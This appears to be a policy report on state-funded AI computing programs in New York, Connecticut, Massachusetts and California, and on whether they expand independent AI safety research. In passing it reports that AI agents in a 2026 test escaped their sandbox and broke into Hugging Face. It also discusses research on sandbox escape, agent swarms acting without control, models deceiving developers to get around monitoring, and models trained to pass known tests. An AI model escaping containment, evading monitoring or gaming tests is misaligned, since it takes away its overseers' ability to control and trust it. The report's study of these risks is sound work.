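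The University of Rochester published more detail about how it chooses projects. An internal committee appointed by the vice president for research reviewed proposals for the 2025 call. Applicants had to show that they would use the machines effectively and to describe the scientific results they might achieve. The university expected teams to have significant computing experience and preferred that they test their work on a local cluster first. It gave priority to proposals with a plan for outside funding and to those aligned with research that had or expected a grant.

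These are sensible ways to avoid wasting an expensive machine, but they also favor established groups. A new interpretability lab with a good idea and a capable student but no grant would be at a disadvantage to a medical team with years of federal funding.

Other members add their own steps. The Rochester Institute of Technology requires an onboarding session before anyone can log in. Mount Sinai requires every PI and user to sign a data use agreement, and it bars clinical data from the system, even if de-identified (Mount Sinai, *New York State’s Empire AI*). The ban on clinical data should rarely affect someone who studies the internals of an open-weight language model.

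None of the criteria that New York's universities have published gives credit for safety research. Columbia describes Empire AI's purpose as advancing "safe, equitable, and responsible AI research", but doesn't list safety among its criteria for proposals. Empire AI's terms require users to follow their institution's standards of ethics and scientific integrity, which cover how people conduct research, not what they study. A PI could use the statement of broader impact to argue that a project would make AI safer, and a sympathetic committee might agree. But most campuses have published little about their criteria, so some committees may already give weight to safety.

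### Connecticut's small grants

Connecticut's program is much smaller and pays for credits on existing computers instead of building a new one. The state's Office of Higher Education funds the credits, and the Connecticut AI Alliance, a consortium of 21 colleges and universities, distributes them to faculty. The credits cover Google's cloud services and Unity, a computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that has A100 and H100 GPUs (Connecticut AI Alliance's *AI Computing Access Program*).

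The alliance divides the program into four tracks. Its 2026 application forms gave a budget for each:

| Track | Typical award | Budget on the 2026 form |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty and graduate research | $2,000 to $25,000 | About $300,000 |
| Undergraduate capstone and design projects | $1,000 to $10,000 | About $200,000 |
| AI in general education courses | $200 to $3,000 | About $150,000 |
| Dedicated AI courses | $500 to $5,000 per section | About $100,000 |

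Those budgets add up to about $750,000, but the Connecticut AI Alliance's program guide for the same round gave a total of $275,200 for all four tracks, as did the slides for its March 2026 information session. The research track's $300,000 alone exceeds that total. The forms may show an earlier plan or a budget for more than one round. The lower total is more plausible, since it is exact and appears in two documents.

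The first round supported 34 projects at 13 of the 21 institutions. If the alliance awarded the whole $275,200, the average award was about $8,100. At the commercial price implied by Harrison's estimate, around $4 per H100-hour, the average award would buy roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, the same as Columbia's first grant. The largest research award, $25,000, would buy a little over 6,000. So although Connecticut spends far less than New York, an individual researcher there may not start with much less computing time.

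Unlike Empire AI's SUs, Connecticut's credits can also cover the fees for testing closed models, because researchers can use commercial models, including Gemini and Claude, through Google's Vertex AI service. The research form gives red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as an example of a suitable use. Testers would still have to be careful, because the guide requires them to follow the cloud provider's terms and prohibits creating harmful content.

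For the research track, the Connecticut AI Alliance published a complete scoring scheme, with 100 points in all:

- 30 for scientific merit and significance
- 20 for the feasibility of the project and the case for the computing it needs
- 15 for the training and mentoring of graduate students
- 10 for responsible AI and data practices
- 10 for expected results and plans to share them
- 10 for the record and qualifications of the team
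- 5, as a bonus, for collaboration between institutions or with outside partners.

The guide describes a 30-point scale instead, so the committee may have converted the scores or used a simpler version. Faculty from the member institutions score the applications, and reviewers step aside when they have a conflict of interest. The alliance's program office then makes the awards, considering the scores, the money left in each track, the spread of awards across places and types of institution, and the program's statewide mission.

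Applicants can tick "AI Safety, Security, & Adversarial ML" as a research area on the form, but doing so earns no points. The closest thing to a safety criterion is the ten points for responsible practices. The questions in that section cover personal data, ethics approval, work with military or surveillance uses, and how the team will protect model weights and passwords. A project to improve medical imaging could earn all ten points by handling patient data well, while a project to detect deception in language models would get no extra points for its subject. An interpretability team could gain an advantage only under scientific merit, if the reviewers considered the problem important.

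The alliance is taking applications for spring 2027 from December 1 to 14, 2026, and expects to announce awards by January 8. It plans further rounds for the summer and fall. Three rounds a year should let researchers respond to new models more easily than New York's annual call does, but Connecticut, like New York, requires a faculty PI for research awards.

Massachusetts may turn out to be more open than either state, since it has promised outside users at least 40% of AICR's time. In late 2025, however, the Massachusetts AI Hub's page on the system listed no prices, selection criteria or limits on each applicant's time. A small nonprofit testing group would benefit little if only well-funded startups could afford the price, or if reviewers ranked applicants by how many jobs their projects were expected to create.

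### Who is left out

A safety nonprofit can't apply to Empire AI. The terms require the principal investigator to be a faculty or staff member employed or appointed by a consortium institution. Everyone else on the project must have a current connection to a member institution and live in the United States. The executive director can grant exceptions, but the University at Buffalo tells its researchers that external collaborators may not use the machines.

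The nonprofit's most realistic route is to work with an eligible PI. Its staff can design the experiments, write code and analyze results while the PI's students run the jobs. Data on Empire AI's systems belong to the PI and the project, so the partners should agree beforehand on who may keep and publish them. A university could also give someone from the nonprofit a formal appointment. The Simons Foundation's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI Request for Applications* lets outside nonprofits join a member's project through a subcontract, but only in mathematics and basic science.

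In Connecticut, the lead applicant must hold a faculty position at a member institution, but the alliance encourages outside partnerships. People named in an application may use the award, and the alliance can approve others later. A nonprofit in Hartford therefore seems more likely than one in New York to get direct access through a local professor.

An unaffiliated researcher has fewer options, because they have no institution to sponsor them or sign an agreement on their behalf. One solution is to get a university job. The Secunda Family Foundation pays for postdoctoral researchers who help scientists make better use of Empire AI, and Stony Brook University's *Secunda Family Foundation Cohort 3 Empire Postdoctoral Fellows Program* describes posts that would start in fall 2027. These would suit someone with a doctorate and strong engineering skills, but not a self-taught researcher who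 has published good work online. A successful applicant would also wait most of a year for any computing time.

Graduate students can use Empire AI through a PI's project, but Columbia doesn't let them submit their own proposals. Connecticut AI Alliance's *CAIA AI Computing Access Program* (2026) also states that students "may not apply independently". This matters for safety research because a student may want to work on interpretability in a department where no professor does. The University at Albany does let students and postdocs request access themselves, and its technology staff check their eligibility and the project's fit (UAlbany's *Empire AI Access Request*). But the consortium still requires a faculty or staff PI, so a student there probably needs a sponsor willing to take responsibility for the project, though the sponsor wouldn't have to be an expert in safety.

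A student who can't find a sponsor can try the federal ACCESS program, which lets US-based researchers and educators at the graduate-student level or above lead projects. ACCESS accepts work from any field and reviews larger requests more closely, so a small first experiment should get a lighter review. The basic eligibility rule doesn't mention an employer, but further conditions apply to special cases, which may well include unaffiliated researchers.

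For researchers in other states, the national programs are usually the best alternative. ACCESS is free to them, and the NAIRR pilot is also open to them, according to the University at Buffalo's faculty guide, *Additional Computational Resources*. Applicants compete with researchers across the country instead of those on their own campus. An Ohio professor could also work with a PI in New York, on the same terms as the nonprofit, or join a Connecticut project as a collaborator.

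The regional hubs that NSF plans to support may eventually give them another route. Each hub would be a coalition of colleges and universities from one or more states, working with private industry and philanthropy. A multi-state hub could admit researchers whom New York now turns away because of where they are based. Each coalition's rules will determine whether its hub also admits people who work outside universities.

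## The case that state computing widens independent safety research

On November 10, 2026, Governor Hochul announced that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a new state-backed center at Binghamton University, would test advanced AI systems. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which excerpts a Politico story. The center will use Empire AI's computers. Massachusetts, Connecticut and California have nothing comparable, so the center is the main example supporting the view that public computing programs expand independent safety research.

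### Why a state would pay for testing

Hochul's argument starts from a conflict of interest. A company that sells a model also decides how hard to test it, and a bad result can delay a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Events in 2026 strengthened her case. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Spangler (2026) noted in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that this was one of several such escapes that year. The escapes show that developers' precautions can fail, but they are weaker evidence that developers hide what they find, since Anthropic, for one, announced that it had caught people trying to misuse its models.

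Outside testing would also give legislators evidence that doesn't come from the companies they regulate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of California's AI safety bill, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public unprotected. If only developers can afford the experiments, they control much of the evidence legislators have now and much of what legislators would be waiting for. The committee didn't use this as an argument for public computing, but it may be the best one. Tom Secunda, the New York center's lead donor, made a similar point when he said that the center can "test systems independently and give public officials evidence they can use".

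Supporters add that universities cannot afford the machines on their own. In April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quoted a Washington Post report that Meta was aiming for 350,000 GPUs while Stanford's language processing group had 68. That comparison, from March 2024, is between a whole company and one research group. Rich universities such as Stanford can evidently buy some machines, but Binghamton would find it much harder.

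The Post also reported that academics often team up with technology companies' employees to get computing power and data. This is a stronger point for independent testing than the GPU counts, because a researcher who depends on a company for chips has a reason not to embarrass it, and a state computer removes that reason. According to the same report, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, up from 21% two decades earlier. Better machines might keep a few of them in universities, though high salaries also draw them to industry.

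Hochul's original case for Empire AI also covered "public interest organizations, and small companies", according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*. These groups have gained much less from Empire AI than university researchers have, because they still need a partner at a member institution.

A university or a foundation could pay for computers and researchers, but only a government can also make companies disclose how they handle risk. New York is trying to do both. Supporters expect each effort to make the other more useful, because the disclosures will give researchers specific promises to check, and regulators will have someone able to check them.

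### The center's work, people and money

The center will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models and develop tools, measurements and standards for doing so, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). The state plans to recruit nationally in several areas:

- the mathematical foundations and limits of AI
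- formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification
- the behavior of complex systems that act on their own
- hardware security and privacy
- how models work, and how to align their behavior with intended goals
- AI for scientific research and biosecurity.

This remit clearly covers interpretability and evaluation. It also covers scientific applications in medicine and infrastructure, which could take up much of the center's time without making any AI system safer.

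Its two interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research. Morrisett wants it to study, for example, ways to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers test them) and better methods for evaluating the safeguards that companies put on their models (Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026)). Wing is concerned about swarms of agents that act without human control, and wants it to study how to "first detect that they're going to do harm" and then prevent it.

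University researchers could work on all of these problems using open-weight models. For instance, they could run 50 copies of one model as agents on Beta, give them a shared task and a weak sandbox, and record the models' internal activity to see whether it gives any warning before an escape. State computing should help most with experiments like this, which need many GPUs but don't require a company's permission.

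Hochul said that more than 80 scientists would take part. Hell Gate reported that the center will "employ" about 80, but this is probably wrong. According to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026), which summarizes Columbia's announcement, the researchers will work from their home institutions and use Empire AI's computing. FingerLakes1.com reports the same. So they are affiliates, and most will presumably stay on their own universities' payrolls. The center also intends to hire faculty, researchers and postdoctoral fellows at Binghamton, according to Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research*, which gives no number.

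How much the center adds depends heavily on whether its 80 researchers are new hires. Hiring 80 new safety researchers would be a major expansion of the field outside the frontier labs, while connecting 80 people who already have jobs is a smaller change. Many of them could already apply for Empire AI time through their own universities. The center could still be worthwhile if it gives them money, colleagues and a reason to move from other topics into safety.

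The announced funding totals $55 million. *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), the governor's January announcement, attributes $30 million to a group of donors led by Secunda, though he is often credited with the gift himself. SUNY and the state are investing the other $25 million in research. FingerLakes1.com also mentions state operating and capital support but gives no amount.

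Nobody has announced how long the $55 million should last. Over five years it would provide $11 million a year, or about $137,500 for each of 80 researchers. That might pay for one postdoc each, including benefits, with little left for API fees or software engineers. The center will probably spend much of the money on its own hires at Binghamton. The budget is substantial for a university center but small for testing "the world's most powerful AI systems", as Hochul described the task to News 12.

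She also said, incorrectly, that the researchers would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". Aurora, a US Energy Department supercomputer in Illinois, has more than 60,000 GPUs, compared with Empire AI's 480.

### What companies must disclose under the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. From that date, according to Spangler and FingerLakes1.com, they must

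- be registered with the state's new AI oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT);
- publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models;
- file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks with DIGIT;
- publish information about their models;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

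FingerLakes1.com reported that the last two duties also apply to smaller frontier developers. Companies that break the law face civil penalties. In the July 2025 version of California's similar bill, critical incidents included a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it.

News reports differ on what the center will do with the frameworks. Hell Gate reported that the center's researchers will assess them, while Politico reported only that Hochul's office "hopes" they will scrutinize them. FingerLakes1.com described the center as working with DIGIT at the state's request. The researchers will most likely advise DIGIT when it asks, and the state probably has not settled the details yet, or at least has not explained them publicly.

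Much of this advice would require no GPUs, because the frameworks will be public and anyone can point out that a company has left a risk untested or set a vague threshold. Computing becomes useful when researchers want to know whether a promised safeguard works. If a framework relies on a filter that blocks dangerous answers, the center could build a similar filter around an open-weight model on Beta, attack it thousands of times and measure how often it fails. The results would indicate whether the approach is sound. To find out whether the company's own filter works, researchers would still have to test the company's product, and whether they could insist on access is a separate question.

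The quarterly assessments might be more valuable to the center than the frameworks. Companies file them with DIGIT, so they could contain details that other outside researchers never see. Their value to the center depends largely on whether DIGIT can share them.

Test results could also plausibly lead to changes in policy. Spangler reported that DIGIT will write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the RAISE Act. If the center found that a common type of safeguard was easy to defeat, DIGIT could report this and recommend a stricter rule to the Legislature, an audience that few academic safety researchers have.

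The federal government may challenge the disclosure half of New York's plan. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork" of state laws would undermine American innovation. A successful challenge could leave the center with no filings to examine. The research itself would be harder to object to, because a state that pays professors to study AI models isn't regulating anyone. A state that cares about safety therefore has good reason to fund research as well as pass laws.

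### What exists so far

The governor's office has announced the center's launch twice, in January and November 2026. DIGIT took a practical step to prepare in September, when it hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who became its deputy director. It opened its registration portal for developers in November.

By early December the center had a host campus, two interim leaders, a group of affiliated researchers and a promise of $55 million. It had also scheduled an invitation-only meeting for November 12 to 14, where researchers, officials and companies would "lay the groundwork" for working together (Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*). The meeting seems to have taken place, since a headline in Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* says that a conference gathered experts to "sharpen focus for new research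 center". The page's other three headlines are about the gift and the two launches, and none reports a test of an AI system.

The center has not formally started, though Politico reported that it should do so before the RAISE Act takes effect. Permanent directors, the national recruits and the testing program will take longer. This timeline is normal for a center that got its first money less than a year ago. But the researchers probably won't have a mature way to judge frameworks by January 1, when the companies' duties begin.

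### The safety rationale for CalCompute

The case in California rests more on the history of a bill, SB 53, than on anything the state has built. AI safety groups supported the bill from the start. Two of its three sponsoring organizations, Encode and the Secure AI Project, work on AI safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, is an advocacy group concerned with economic power. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters also included Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which both do technical safety research and might have wanted to use a state computer.

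It is hard to tell how much these groups cared about CalCompute. The passage the committee quoted from the sponsors' joint letter is entirely about whistleblowers. The groups may have mainly wanted the whistleblower provisions and seen CalCompute as a welcome extra.

Senator Wiener, the bill's author, described CalCompute differently as the bill progressed. In April he told the Senate committee that it would "conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large AI models. In July he told the Assembly committee that the cluster would give startups and researchers the resources "needed to develop large-scale AI systems". Developing such systems is capability research or business unless it is meant to help answer a safety question. In its own summary in the same document, the Assembly committee wrote that CalCompute would "support AI research and safety testing".

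The enacted law's instructions for CalCompute cover public-benefit research and wider access, but not safety testing. The committee's summary doesn't bind the planners, but a safety researcher on the consortium, if one is ever appointed, could cite it to argue for reserving some computing capacity for evaluation.

The Assembly committee also gave a good argument for public computing, perhaps unintentionally. It proposed annual third-party audits of large developers, but not until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement, but the proposed delay reflected a real shortage of people who can check a developer's work. A public computer would give more people a place to learn how, as long as someone also paid their salaries.

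### Where the evidence is missing

For state computing to widen independent safety research in the way its supporters hope, six things have to be true.

1. People outside the companies need to check how safe AI models are. The escapes of 2026 are good evidence for this.
2. Universities cannot get enough computing on their own. This holds for most of them, though less for the richest.
3. States can provide it. New York has; California has not.
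4. Safety researchers receive a useful share. New York has promised the center access to Empire AI, but the announcements describe no reserved share.
5. They use it for work that they could not otherwise have done. The center has yet to publish any work.
6. Their findings apply to the models that companies sell, and companies or officials act on them. DIGIT offers a way for this to happen, but it is untested.

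The promised access to Empire AI could add a great deal of computing for safety research or very little, depending on how time is allocated. If each of the 80 researchers received an average project under the consortium's planning assumptions, together they would need 1.6 million SUs a year, about a quarter of Alpha and Beta's combined capacity, and the universities would have to take that time from other fields. If the affiliates instead have to compete in their campuses' ordinary calls, the center will add little beyond what they could already request.

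Showing that the center led to new work will be difficult because many of its affiliates already had jobs and research programs. If a professor relabeled an existing project as safety research, the center's reported output would rise without any new research being done. An outsider could use Empire AI's published project reports to compare what affiliates did before and after they joined. New hires at Binghamton would be clearer evidence, particularly if they ran experiments on large open-weight models that their previous employers could not support.

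An early sign that findings are reaching the companies' own products would be a first annual report from DIGIT that relies on tests the center ran, not only on documents the companies wrote.

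## The case that the programs mainly support science and business

Governor Hochul now describes Empire AI partly as a tool for testing AI systems, but in early 2024 she promoted it largely as economic development. She hoped it would make New York the next Silicon Valley and called it "our Erie Canal moment", after the waterway that made the state a center of trade (WSKG's *Artificial intelligence initiative could be New York state's next Erie Canal* (2024)).

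Many critics and defenders of public computing agree that it mostly serves science and business. The critics object that it subsidizes technology companies in the name of the public good, while the defenders reply that the money is meant for science and growth.

### Public computing as a subsidy

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made this argument before any of these state programs existed. In October 2021, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) urged the federal government to reconsider the national computing resource that became NAIRR. They argued that only a few companies had computers on the necessary scale and the software researchers use on them, so the government would have to license both from those companies. They said a program meant to weaken the companies' dominance would instead pay them and make researchers more dependent on them. Meredith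 Whittaker, a cofounder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. The two groups wanted the government to spend the money on scholarships, fellowships, neglected fields of research and audits of companies' AI systems.

The licensing argument doesn't fit New York well, because the state owns the facility and a nonprofit runs it. The two groups had seen "no plausible path" to a resource that didn't depend on the technology industry. Three years later New York had its own machine, though the groups could fairly reply that 480 GPUs is not the scale they had in mind. The argument doesn't fit California well either, because state law requires a publicly owned system. It fits Connecticut better, since grants there pay partly for Google's cloud services, but the sums are small.

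The critique of chip sales holds up better. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, pointed out that Nvidia is "one layer down" from the cloud companies. Nvidia made the GPUs in both of Empire AI's machines. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) add in *Artificial Power* that Nvidia gains when governments build their own AI computers because this makes it less dependent on a few giant customers. But Empire AI is a very small customer. It expects to spend a total of $106 million on suppliers outside New York by 2027. Stargate, a private data center venture that *Artificial Power* also discusses, announced plans for $500 billion, nearly 5,000 times as much.

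Myers West worried more broadly that "democratizing" AI might spread its rewards to "just a slightly larger handful of companies". That concern applies most to Massachusetts, where startups will share AICR with the universities.

A larger share for safety research wouldn't necessarily satisfy AI Now. Brennan and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk has distracted from harms that AI already causes, and that most government safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry. Independent audits of companies' products would come closer to what AI Now wants, although Whittaker called auditing "just the floor".

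The free-market critics worry more about waste. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute think tank, responded to Hochul's original proposal with *Empire AI another New York boondoggle*, which predicted "cronyism, self-dealing, and wasted tax dollars". The article compared the plan with a solar panel factory in Buffalo on which New York spent nearly $1 billion. The factory never made many solar panels, and Tesla now leases it for $1 a year.

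City Journal also doubted that universities could supervise such a complex project. That doubt now looks too strong, since Alpha and Beta both work, although the permanent center is about two years late. City Journal mainly disputed the promise of startups and jobs, and had no objection to helping universities study AI.

Writing more generally about New York's economic policy, Reinvent Albany estimates in *Watchdog Testimony Calls for Legislature to Make Fact-Based Policy, Curtail Corporate Subsidies* (2026) that state and local governments spend $11 billion a year on corporate subsidies. The group argues that education, child care, transit and power infrastructure do far more for the average person. This argument could count for or against Empire AI, depending on whether one sees the program as a university laboratory or as help for business.

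### Science as the purpose

Havidán Rodríguez, the president of the University at Albany, defended Empire AI as "a powerful tool that enables other groundbreaking scientific discoveries" (University at Albany's *Empire AI Will Boost Tech Leadership, Protect Public's Interests* (2024)). The university's examples were weather prediction, disease research and genetic fingerprinting. On this view, a meteorologist who trains a storm model on Beta is using it as the state intended.

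*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) gives the economic argument for such spending. A public good, such as a published scientific result, is something that nobody can be kept from using and that isn't diminished by use. Its creators capture little of its value, so they usually need outside support. Universities create many public goods and increasingly need GPUs to do so, but they cannot afford enough GPUs, so Nagar and Eaves want governments to provide more. They estimate that the NAIRR pilot offers the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, which they consider too little for the whole American research community.

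Nagar and Eaves leave open whether public programs should serve American startups, since these companies may be able to raise private money. EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing program, admits companies that commit to publishing the results of their work. A similar rule in Massachusetts would answer part of the subsidy critique, because the public would get some research even from a startup that failed.

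None of these defenders discusses how much computing AI safety should get. Their position implies that a program hasn't failed if safety gets only a small share, because speeding up drug discovery already serves its purpose. But the public goods argument applies at least as strongly to safety research, because a company can patent a drug but would struggle to make money from discovering that a common safeguard fails. Nagar and Eaves's reasoning therefore supports funding safety research on the same basis as biology, and probably before startups.

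### What the states ask for

Governments often have several aims for public computing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) found that these aims range from economic competitiveness to public-interest innovation and can conflict.

New York's legislature wrote some of its aims into a reporting law. Under New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024), Empire State Development must publish an annual report on the Buffalo institute from May 1, 2027. The report must include

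- the institute's effect on job creation
- the number of small businesses with access to the computer
- the state's investment and the other money it attracted
- the private and academic partners
- the areas of research
- progress toward the institute's goals and mission.

None of the required items concerns safety. The agency could describe safety work under research areas or mission, but it could also write a complete report without mentioning it. The law requires the agency to describe "noteworthy projects" only for years when the institute is fully operational. The permanent center should begin operating in late summer 2028, so the agency may be able to leave projects out until its May 2029 report.

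Massachusetts puts even more emphasis on business. MassTech described AICR as a resource for "startups, businesses, researchers and educators", in that order. Governor Healey hoped it would help build "more responsible" AI and benefit the economy, and her technology secretary, Jason Snyder, mentioned life sciences and energy. In October 2025 the Massachusetts AI Hub gave $2.8 million to seven projects that apply specialized models to problems in the state's main industries, which suggests what the Hub considers useful AI. At a December 2025 event to promote the state's AI work, the organizers' stated aims were innovation, economic growth, workforce development and public benefit (BU Today's *Massachusetts Officials Praise Statewide AI Progress at BU Event* (2025)).

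Even California's CalCompute, which came out of a safety bill, has been promoted partly in economic terms. When SB 53 passed the Legislature, Senator Scott Wiener's office described CalCompute as "an industrial policy for AI" that would serve startups and researchers.

### The economic-impact study

The most detailed case for Empire AI's economic value is the December 2025 study by HR&A Advisors. In its press release, Empire AI calls the study "independent" but acknowledges that Friends of Empire AI commissioned it.

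The study's main figure is a potential gain of $266 million a year in research productivity. HR&A calculated it in four steps:

1. It added up the 2024 output of three groups of New York industries: technology and digital media, advanced manufacturing and clean technology, and biotechnology and life sciences. The total was $257.2 billion.
2. It assumed that these industries spend between 4% and 12% of their output on research and development, or $22.1 billion altogether.
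3. It assumed that AI would raise productivity growth in this research from 0.9% to 2.1% a year, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. The higher figure comes from a 2022 paper by the economists Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson.
4. It multiplied $22.1 billion by 1.2%.

Over ten years the gain comes to about $2.7 billion, more than five times Empire AI's announced funding.

The calculation uses no numbers that depend on Empire AI, so it would produce the same $266 million if the computer had half as many GPUs or didn't exist. HR&A makes the estimate conditional on tools and models from Empire AI becoming standard in these industries. But even if they did, HR&A would be crediting one university computer with all the productivity that AI might add to research in three large sectors. Companies in those sectors can also buy commercial AI, and would have gained much of this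 productivity without Empire AI.

Empire AI also overstated the result. Its press release says that wide use of its tools could "effectively double R&D productivity", and the study's summary has a similar line. In the calculation, the growth rate of productivity doubles, not productivity itself. At 2.1% a year, productivity would take about 33 years to double. (The ten-year total has the opposite problem. If growth really were 1.2 points higher every year, the gains would accumulate, and on the study's own assumptions they would exceed $14 billion.)

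The estimates for construction and equipment are firmer because they start from Empire AI's spending plans. HR&A used IMPLAN, a standard model that traces purchases among 528 economic sectors. HR&A estimated that $90 million of spending inside New York would generate $155 million in economic output, $67 million in labor income and 750 job-years. A job-year is one job for one year, so this averages a little under 200 jobs at a time from 2024 to 2027.

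These jobs are a weak argument for an AI computer, because the state would also have created jobs by spending the same $90 million on bridges. The study doesn't compare Empire AI with other uses of the money, and it leaves out the cost of staff and electricity. Based on the whole $196 million investment, each job-year costs about $261,000.

The study also includes ten research projects, which HR&A chose for their potential benefits and to cover the six founding academic members. They show what researchers can do with Alpha but are not a representative sample. HR&A sorted all 139 projects then on record by industry, placing 52 in technology and digital media, 47 in biotechnology and life sciences, and 40 in advanced manufacturing and clean technology. HR&A did not use a safety category, so an interpretability project would probably have gone under technology and digital media.

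One project in that category is hard to classify as either safety or capability research. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, is developing language models with a "regulation knob" that lets users steer the output with good and bad examples. HR&A expects this to make AI tools safer in places such as hospitals, but it could also make them better products. Weinberger said that without Empire AI the team would have had to turn to the private sector, "and then we couldn't publish our work", which is better evidence for the public-goods argument than the $266 million figure.

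A study that measures benefits in economic output would miss most of the value of safety research. If researchers using Beta found a dangerous flaw in a model and its developer delayed the release, output might even fall in the short run.

### The Simons Foundation's call

The Simons Foundation is one of Empire AI's main private funders and has provided $75 million to support the participation of CUNY and the foundation's own Flatiron Institute. In September 2026 it offered another $6 million for two-year research projects that use Empire AI's machines, according to its *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects*. The eligible fields are computational astrophysics and physics, computational biology, mathematics, neuroscience and computational physical chemistry.

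The Simons Foundation plans to make six to 12 awards of either $500,000 or $1 million, depending on the number of winners (University at Albany's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI*). Applications closed on December 1, and the projects will run from June 2027 to May 2029.

Each project must develop and use foundational machine learning models to solve an important problem in one of the eligible fields, which don't include AI safety or computer science. A mathematician studying why neural networks behave as they do might qualify, but a team testing language models for deception almost certainly would not.

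The projects could also use a lot of computing time, because each must run on several GPU servers at once. If 12 projects each filled two of Alpha's servers (16 GPUs) all year, they would use about 1.7 million SUs, more than a quarter of the two machines' annual capacity. Few projects run continuously, so actual use may be much lower.

The call is good evidence of what the Simons Foundation wants, but not of what New York wants. The foundation's mission is basic science, and it is spending its own money. New York's plans include the Binghamton safety center, which has about nine times as much money.

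### From aims to effects

A program's stated aims can be a poor predictor of who uses it. New York's reporting law requires the state to count the small businesses that get access to Empire AI, but few small businesses can meet the consortium's eligibility rules, so the first count could be zero. The law doesn't mention safety, yet the state has promised the Binghamton center use of the machines.

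Empire AI can serve purposes not named in the law because its GPUs are general-purpose and its software schedules jobs without regard to their subject. A researcher can use the same B200 to predict a protein's shape and to look for signs of deception in a language model.

Stated aims matter more when people have to choose between projects. A campus committee that sees Empire AI as a tool for science may favor a strong biology proposal over an equally strong interpretability proposal. An agency that has to report job creation may prefer projects that create jobs.

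A state can give a large share of its computing to science without subsidizing frontier AI. A model that finds aggressive prostate cancers in tissue images may save lives, but it won't make the next version of ChatGPT more capable. Critics who object to capability research need to show that a project produces methods useful well beyond its own field, as some projects do. HR&A describes a neuroscience group at NYU that trained neural networks to imitate decisions in the brain and, in the process, developed a more effective way to train AI systems. A project's subject therefore doesn't fully settle whether it advances frontier AI, though most medical and climate projects probably do little to advance it.

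Science could still crowd out safety research, since more researchers want time on Empire AI than it can serve. To measure this, the universities would need to publish how many safety proposals they receive and reject. Critics will have a stronger case that the program's aims are shaping its results if many safety researchers apply and most are rejected, but if few apply, the committees' preference for medicine isn't the main problem.

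A condition on New York's next payment to Empire AI could guarantee safety research a share of computing time, but only if the state enforced it. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* says such conditions need binding language, independent checks and automatic repayment when a recipient breaks them. AI Now wrote these requirements for federal support to private data centers, but New York could adapt them by withholding part of the payment until Empire AI showed that safety projects had received an agreed number of GPU-hours.

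## The case that safety researchers lack other things more than computing

Reserving GPU-hours for safety projects, as New York could do through its payments to Empire AI, helps only researchers who are short of GPUs. A professor who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra deceives its users needs OpenAI's permission to look inside the model. To test it from outside, the professor needs money to pay for the service and some assurance that OpenAI won't close the account. The professor's university may also have to approve the arrangement first.

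Computer scientists and lawyers have made this case about access and legal protection, and a chemist has made it about university approval. They don't argue that computing is unimportant. But if they are right, many experiments on commercial models would be just as hard to run even with more GPUs in Buffalo.

### What a model's replies can and cannot show

Outside testers of closed models have mostly had black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but see nothing in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little for a thorough audit. Finding an input that makes the model fail proves that it can fail, but finding none shows much less, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

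Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. A tester could ask a model the same thousand questions twice, once as a conservative and once as a liberal, and compare the answers. Matching answers would be reassuring, but question 1,001 might still produce a difference. With white-box access, the tester could train a probe on the model's internal activity to see whether it can tell the two users apart. If it can't, the model probably has no information on which to treat them differently. (The probe may also fail because it is a bad probe, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.)

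Black-box testers also can't examine a system's parts separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, they often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

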